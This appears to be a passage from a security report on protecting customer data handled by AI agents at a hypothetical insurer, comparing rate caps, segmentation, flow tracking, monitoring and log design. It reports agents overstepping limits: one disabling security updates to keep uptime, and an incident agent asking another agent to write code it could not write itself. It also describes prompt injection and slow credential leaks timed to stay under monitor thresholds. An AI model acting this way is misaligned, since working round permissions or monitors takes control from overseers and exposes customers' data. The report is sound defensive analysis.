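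The insurer could respond faster. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to software that cut off whoever used it. The attacker's first refused request came within 303 milliseconds of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An attacker reading 100 records a second would get about 30 in that time. But the delay was measured from the decoy login, and a real attacker might read thousands of records before that.

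Capping the rate at which an agent can read records achieves the same result even when humans respond slowly. The database has to enforce the cap and count records rather than queries, because a single query can return thousands of records. The cap also has to spread reads out over time. With a quota of 60 records that resets on the hour, an agent could read 60 just before the reset and 60 just after, for a total of 120 within minutes.

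The cap would affect legitimate work too. The agent's search by surname, which returned 60 customers, would use up an hour's allowance. That might be a good reason to make the agent search by policy number. After a storm, though, the insurer would need to raise the cap or run more agents, and each extra agent would have its own allowance.

A cap on records per hour only slows an agent down. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents. In that time, an agent limited to 60 records an hour could read 12,960, more than twice the number in a segment.

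### Slow leaks

An attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it, and a monitor that checks each action separately may flag none of them. Chauhan and Revankar tested a monitor that keeps a running total of how much each reply seems to reveal about a secret, using 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations in which an agent leaked credentials a little at a time. Checks on single turns caught at most 12% of the leaks, while the running total caught 90% without wrongly blocking anything.

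The conversations the monitor missed had leaked early and ended before the total reached the threshold. Starting a new session also resets the total, and the monitor did not examine the arguments of tool calls, where an agent would often use a credential. The insurer's task is easier in one respect, because it can count records exactly instead of estimating. The database can count the different customers whose records each agent reads per claim, per day and per month, and keep these counts when a session ends. The count per claim is probably the most useful, since a burst pipe claim rarely involves more than two or three households.

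### Agents that share an account

If the insurer's 20 agents share one login, the log cannot show which one read a record. A cap on the login's reads would either be too low for 20 agents or let one agent read 20 times its share. Disabling the login to stop one agent would also stop the other 19.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity, which solves most of this. In Ghifiardi's tests with several attacking agents, each agent had a signed identity, and the software cut off three of them without affecting the rest. Separate identities do not show who started a task that passes through several agents, so each handover has to include the task number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents.

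### Too many alerts

ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would produce about 100 false alarms daily. Zavrak cites another detector that did much worse, flagging 66.7% of harmless activity.

Of the ADR alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed, 49% were false, 34% were real, and 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues explain that many of the false alarms were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, such as those analysing large amounts of code. Staff still received more credential alerts than they could review by hand, which was another reason for automatic blocking, even though one real alert in three seems a manageable rate for a security team.

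The insurer can choose how many alerts to accept. When Li and colleagues skipped the cheap first stage and sent everything to the stronger model, ADR caught about 80% of attacks instead of 67%, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more. The insurer might want that setting for agents that can read medical notes and the cheaper one for agents that only book plumbers. Caps also help, because staff can take longer over each alert when an agent can read only one record a minute.

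### Logs full of sensitive data

A complete log of the claims agent's work would contain the bank details and medical notes that the other controls are meant to protect. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 entries across 16 of 45 sessions. Nearly all were in the agents' own messages and tool arguments. A version of the log that went through a privacy filter before storage had no such strings.

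Filtering is harder when the log has to serve as evidence. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes that nobody can delete personal data from a log that nobody can alter. It proposes sorting the fields of each action into three groups. The log keeps harmless fields unchanged, such as the number of attachments. It reduces identifying fields to the part a rule needs, such as the domain of an email address, and omits all other fields. It also stores a digest, a fixed-length code computed from the complete original. An auditor who obtains the original email can recompute the code and confirm that it matches.

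The design comes from a company that runs it in a few private pilots. An early version of one reduction preserved the identifier it was supposed to remove. Another weakness is that anyone who can guess most of an action can test the remaining possibilities against the digest, and an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values. Computing the digest with a secret key would prevent this, but the auditor would then need the key.

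Shortening the entries does little to limit what they reveal. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) found that an observer who saw only 20 characters of each argument, along with details such as the tool's name, could infer almost as much as one who saw the full calls (0.24 against 0.26 on its leakage measure). *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, always records usage figures but stores prompts and tool arguments only for users who opt in. This respects users' privacy, but it would work poorly for the insurer, because a dishonest user could decline.

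Minimising the log also conflicts with detection, because Zavrak's results show that detectors need the content. The insurer can do both by letting the monitor read the content as it passes and then storing only references to it. A log entry could give the customer number, the columns and the claim, while the values stay in the customer table. Authorised investigators could look up the values there, provided the database keeps old versions of changed records. Free text such as outgoing emails would need separate encrypted storage with a short retention period.

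Some sensitive content will remain in the log, so it needs its own access rules. Uber removes credentials from its records where it can, keeps the records for 13 months and lets only security staff read them. The insurer should also block its claims agents from reading the log, or a planted instruction could make an agent retrieve the log instead of the customer table.

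## Perimeter and data-centric controls compared, threat by threat

An insurer with a limited budget has to choose which controls to set up first based on the threats it expects. The table compares five kinds of control against six threats. "Limits" means a control reduces the chance or size of a leak, and "misses" means it makes little or no difference. Nobody has tested all five controls against all six threats, so the entries are judgements based on how each control works.

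| Threat | Boundary | Minimisation | Segmentation | Flow tracking | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | Mostly stops | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Stolen agent credential | Limits | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Prompt injection | Limits | Limits | Limits | Mostly stops | Limits |
| Honest but over-broad query | Misses | Mostly stops | Limits | Limits | Limits |
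| Compromised tool | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses |
| Agent using unauthorised means | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Segmentation is the only control that helps against all six threats, but it never prevents a leak by itself, because an agent or thief can still take whatever is in the segment.

### Outsiders and stolen credentials

A firewall keeps out most people who have no login. It fails when an outsider finds a flaw in something that has to accept connections, such as the insurer's website. Segmentation then limits the damage if the website's server cannot reach the customer database, and monitoring may reveal the intruder, especially if they open a decoy record. Minimisation limits what the agent reads but not what the insurer stores, so it helps only by leaving fewer copies of the data in the agent's memory and logs. Flow tracking does not help, because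 it checks the agent's actions and this intruder is not using the agent.

Minimisation and flow tracking are no better against someone who steals the agent's database key, because the thief can send their own queries straight to the database. A boundary helps if the database accepts the key only from the agent's own server. Segmentation determines whether the key exposes five values for one claim or 200,000 across a whole segment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners warn that thieves get hold of keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. They add that monitoring tuned to normal behaviour may not detect an impostor until something clearly abnormal happens. A cap on records per hour would still slow the thief down.

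### Planted instructions and careless queries

Flow tracking can stop most data theft by prompt injection because it checks the recipient even when an attacker has fooled the model. This works only if the labels are correct and every outgoing action goes through the check. Minimisation leaves less data in the agent's context for an attacker to take, but the agent can still fetch more, up to the limit that segmentation sets. Monitoring may flag an unusual query, but often only after the first records have been taken.

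In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), instead calls a boundary control, a strict list of allowed destinations, the strongest control against prompt injection. Clinton's reason is that a compromised agent then cannot send data anywhere the attacker controls. Such a list is in effect flow tracking with a single label, because any data may go to any destination on it. That is enough when every permitted recipient may see everything the agent reads, which is not the case for the claims agent.

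When the agent searches by surname and gets 60 customers, it is using its own login for a real task, so a firewall would not block the search. Minimisation mostly prevents the agent from seeing the extra customers if ordinary software fetches the five fields and passes them to the agent. Telling the agent to read less is weaker. With 20 randomly assigned segments, the search would return about three customers instead of 60. Flow tracking lets the agent read all the records it finds but can stop it from sending them to the plumber. Monitoring can flag a claim that involves 60 people.

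### Compromised tools and rule-breaking agents

The insurer's firewall does not protect against a break-in at the plumbing firm, and its logs show only what the agent sent. Minimisation and flow tracking can keep bank details from reaching the booking system, but neither can protect the address, because the plumber needs it.

Boundary controls and segmentation are more useful when the compromised tool runs on the insurer's own servers. Limiting the tool to listed destinations can stop it from uploading data elsewhere, and giving it its own narrow credential keeps it from using the agent's wider permissions. The Five Eyes agencies also describe attackers publishing malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard, neutral format.

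Even without an attacker, an agent may break rules to finish its task. The agencies give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Clinton describes a milder, real case. Anthropic used an agent to help with technical incidents. It could read logs and post messages but could not change code. In November 2025 the company upgraded the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived yet, and asked a second agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

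Clinton concludes that the controls worked, since the one risky step still required a human. That seems fair, but the case also shows that segmenting permissions between two agents is less effective if one can ask the other for help. Minimisation has a similar weakness, because an agent that lacks a piece of data may search for it. An agent that exploits a flaw in the server may avoid flow tracking's checks, though isolation makes that harder. Monitoring helps only if staff recognise a serious alert, which did not happen before the Hugging Face break-in.

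### What boundary controls still do well

A firewall can block outsiders without information about the data behind it, so the insurer can use one from the first day to protect even old claim letters that nobody has labelled. Boundary controls also restrict where an agent can send data, and they protect the software that enforces data-centric rules.

Perimeter controls are weaker at containing an intruder who is already inside. In its zero-trust guide for agents, Anthropic treats network segmentation as only a backstop, according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access-control software. An attacker who crosses one network boundary can use the services on the other side if they accept any caller. Each service should therefore accept connections only from callers listed in its own policy. At the insurer, the payment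 service would refuse a request from the booking software even if both ran on the same network.

### Which controls address which leaks

Lahjouji and Colaco compare nine mechanisms against six kinds of leak instead of six threats:

- **Direct:** the agent reveals data in its answer.
- **Intermediate:** data escapes through a query, tool call or message along the way.
- **Structural:** the names of tables and columns, or details of an index, give something away.
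- **Inferred:** someone works out a fact that the agent never stated.
- **Combined:** several harmless releases add up to a harmful one.
- **Inappropriate:** data goes to the wrong recipient, or serves a purpose its subject did not agree to.

They also rate how mature each mechanism is for use with agents.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Leaks it does not address |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Mature | Inferred, combined |
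| Information-flow control | Emerging | None |
| Checking each action against a policy | Emerging | Structural, inferred |
| Redaction, pseudonyms and similar changes | Mature | None |
| Differential privacy and other formal methods | Emerging | Direct, intermediate, structural, inappropriate |
| Encrypted or hardware-protected search | Emerging | Direct, combined, inappropriate |
| Training or prompting models to judge what is appropriate | Emerging | Intermediate, structural |
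| Human oversight and negotiation | Early | Structural |
| Auditing and records of where data came from | Mature | None |

"None" includes partial coverage, such as auditing, which detects leaks but does not prevent them. The comparison has no row for firewalls, so it cannot show whether an organisation still needs a boundary. It also mostly assumes an "honest but curious" adversary, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than they should. Some controls that work against a curious data provider would fail against a malicious agent.

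### Is information-flow control the best addition?

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that a builder who can add only one advanced mechanism to access control should choose information-flow control, because it alone covers both inferred and combined leaks, which have the least protection. They consider access control the primary control because it limits what an agent can reach before any leak occurs.

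The argument is strong for combined leaks. If an agent draws on two customers' records, its message carries the restrictions of both, even if each fact would be harmless separately. The argument is weaker for inferred leaks. In the earlier example, subtracting one total of medical payments from another revealed that one household had received £8,000. Flow tracking would give both totals the strict label of the underlying records, so nobody outside the claims team could see them. But the insurer may have calculated those totals for other people to use, and if it relaxes the labels, anyone who receives both totals can do the subtraction.

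Whether "alone" is accurate also depends on how much partial coverage counts. Differential privacy, for example, is marked as at least partly addressing both kinds of leak. The comparison shows what each mechanism can address but omits drawbacks, such as the fewer completed tasks or additional approval requests that often come with flow tracking.

The conclusion fits the claims agent well, because that agent reads strangers' emails alongside private records and writes to many different people. An agent that only prepares internal reports would probably get most of the same protection from a short list of allowed destinations, at much lower cost.

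### No benchmark covers the whole agent

Lahjouji and Colaco also examined 13 families of benchmarks and found that none tests an agent across all its data stores under one stated privacy policy. Their claim that each benchmark exercises a single surface is slightly too strong, because they list Agent Security Bench as covering both tools and memory. Without a combined test, though, an agent could pass separate tests for databases, prompt injection and memory, yet still read a value from a database, save it to memory and later forward it to another agent.

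A test for the insurer might start with one rule, such as "bank details may go only to the payment tool". The agent would settle a claim using the customer table, old letters, the booking system, its memory and a fraud agent. The testers would then look for the account number everywhere except the payment tool. They would also check that the customer got paid, because an agent that did nothing would pass the leak check.

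Without such a test, the insurer cannot predict how well its controls will work together by adding up published results, because two controls might block the same attacks or leave the same route open. The survey dates from June 2026, so newer benchmarks may have come closer to such a test. The insurer could also build a small version itself with invented customers.

### What the Five Eyes agencies, Anthropic and others recommend

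The Five Eyes agencies are the most cautious. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest looking for lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. On this advice, the insurer should not run its claims agent at all, because the agent handles bank details and can open medical notes.

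The same guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. Agents limited to low-risk tasks would seldom take such actions, so the agencies may expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks than they advise. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. Until standards and testing methods mature, they would prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

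Clinton argues that refusing requests for agents has its own danger, because employees will connect agents anyway. The security team then has no record of what those agents do and usually no way to turn them off. Clinton does not say how often this happens, and Anthropic profits when companies adopt agents, but the risk is plausible. Approving agents without controls is no answer either, since Clinton expects that to cause incidents. Anthropic's reviewers instead ask four questions about each agent:

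1. What untrusted content does it read?
2. What can it do, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it cause?
4. Can staff see what it does and distinguish its actions from a user's?

The claims agent does badly on the first three. An agent that drafts replies from published policy terms and sees no customer records does much better, and the Five Eyes agencies would probably accept it too. Clinton and the agencies disagree mainly about sensitive work. Clinton would approve some of it under suitable conditions, whereas the agencies advise against it.

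Anthropic's official position is closer to zero trust than to data-centric security. *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announced the company's guide in May, warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. The guide sorts controls into three increasingly strict tiers. According to Pomerium, the lowest tier is enough on its own only for small teams, and even that tier requires cryptographic identities and short-lived credentials.

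Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, highlights the guide's principle of "least agency", limiting an agent's freedom to act as well as its access. The insurer could give its agent a form that looks up one policy number instead of letting it write any query. The guide also distinguishes hard limits, which software enforces, from soft ones, such as an instruction to ask before deleting files. The essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* accepts the guide's engineering but criticises its history and its lack of named authors or sources. The missing sources make it harder to check why a control belongs in a particular tier.

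*The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025), a study for the US think tank R Street, favours voluntary guidelines for each sector over a uniform mandate. It describes basic security practice as the first line of defence and recommends clearly defined tasks, tiered permissions and gradual deployment with a way to roll back. All of this still looks sensible after the incidents of 2026. The study's suggestion to keep changing network addresses and internal settings, so that attackers cannot easily map a system, now looks weaker. This mostly makes attacks more laborious, and Anthropic's guide no longer accepts controls that only add friction, because AI makes repeated attempts easy.

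Companies that sell data-security products favour data-centric controls. In *AI Agent Posture Management*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Patel (2026) argues that identity controls cannot show how sensitive data is or whether an agent uses it. That is largely right, but the same article appears under the same title on the website of BigID, a vendor, with a section promoting the company's data-discovery software. Cyera's *Delivering A New Foundation for Agent Security* locates the real risk in tool calls and database retrievals, not final outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues' measurements of leaks between agents support the general point, though not any particular product.

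Akamai, which sells network segmentation, recommends removing unauthorised network paths. Each company's diagnosis fits what it sells, so buyers should ask for results from tests on their own data, including how much legitimate work the product blocks.

### What the controls cost to run

Data classification probably takes more continuing work than any other part of the data-centric approach. The insurer can label the 40 columns of its customer table in an afternoon, but its documents are harder to label. Suppose it has 300,000 old letters and reports, and a classification tool labels 5% of them with low confidence. If a person takes one minute to check each of these, the work takes 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one full-time employee. This estimate excludes documents that the tool labels wrongly but with high confidence. New documents also arrive every day, and a new use for old data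 can change which label is right.

Buying more tools may not reduce this work. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, warns in *Rethinking Data Security in the AI Era* that tools with different classification rules can mark different data as sensitive, creating more alerts for staff to resolve. For example, one tool might label a repair estimate as ordinary business data, while another labels it as personal because it includes an address.

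Boundary controls cost less at first because they do not need labels, but dividing up an old network is expensive. Resilient Cyber reports that most organisations are still in the first two of the four stages of the US government's zero-trust maturity model, held back by old systems, tight budgets and internal politics. Segmenting a database is usually a smaller project, though every new table needs rules and somebody has to handle work that crosses segments. Minimisation requires a list of the fields each task needs, which staff must update as tasks change.

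Monitoring mainly requires people's time. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. An agent could read almost the whole customer table in that time, even under the hourly cap, so the insurer has to either pay for staff who can respond quickly or let software suspend an agent automatically.

Anthropic's guide gives mixed advice on automatic suspension. Pomerium quotes the guide's principle that organisations should automate the bookkeeping around incidents and leave containment decisions to humans, but also lists automatic containment among the middle-tier controls. A short suspension that staff can reverse would satisfy both, since the software would act within seconds and a person would decide what happens next.

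### An order for a small organisation

A small organisation cannot do all this at once. Suppose an insurance broker with ten employees wants an agent to help answer customers' emails. A reasonable order would be:

1. **Secure the basics.** Install updates, require strong logins and keep the firewall. An intruder who controls the server can bypass most of the later controls.
2. **Start without sensitive data.** The first agent could answer questions about published policy terms. If a search page would do the job, the broker doesn't need an agent.
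3. **Restrict the agent's account.** Give it its own short-lived credential, only the permissions it needs, and no ability to send or delete anything. It can draft emails for employees to check and send.
4. **Limit destinations and speed.** Allow connections only to the services the agent uses, and cap how many records it can read. Somebody should also test the off switch.
5. **Keep logs and read them.** Pomerium passes on the guide's advice to measure two things first: how long it takes a person to notice a problem, and what share of alerts anyone investigates.
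6. **Classify data as agents need it.** Before an agent reads customer records, label the tables and documents it will use and add rules for rows and columns. The rest can wait.
7. **Add flow tracking when drafts become a bottleneck.** The broker needs it once an agent sends private information without a person checking each message.

Flow tracking comes last here, even though Lahjouji and Colaco rate it as the best advanced addition. It can wait because an employee does the same job by checking the recipient and contents of each draft. That works for 20 emails a day but probably not for 500, when tired staff would start approving drafts without reading them. The broker would also do better to buy flow tracking as part of its agent software than to build it.
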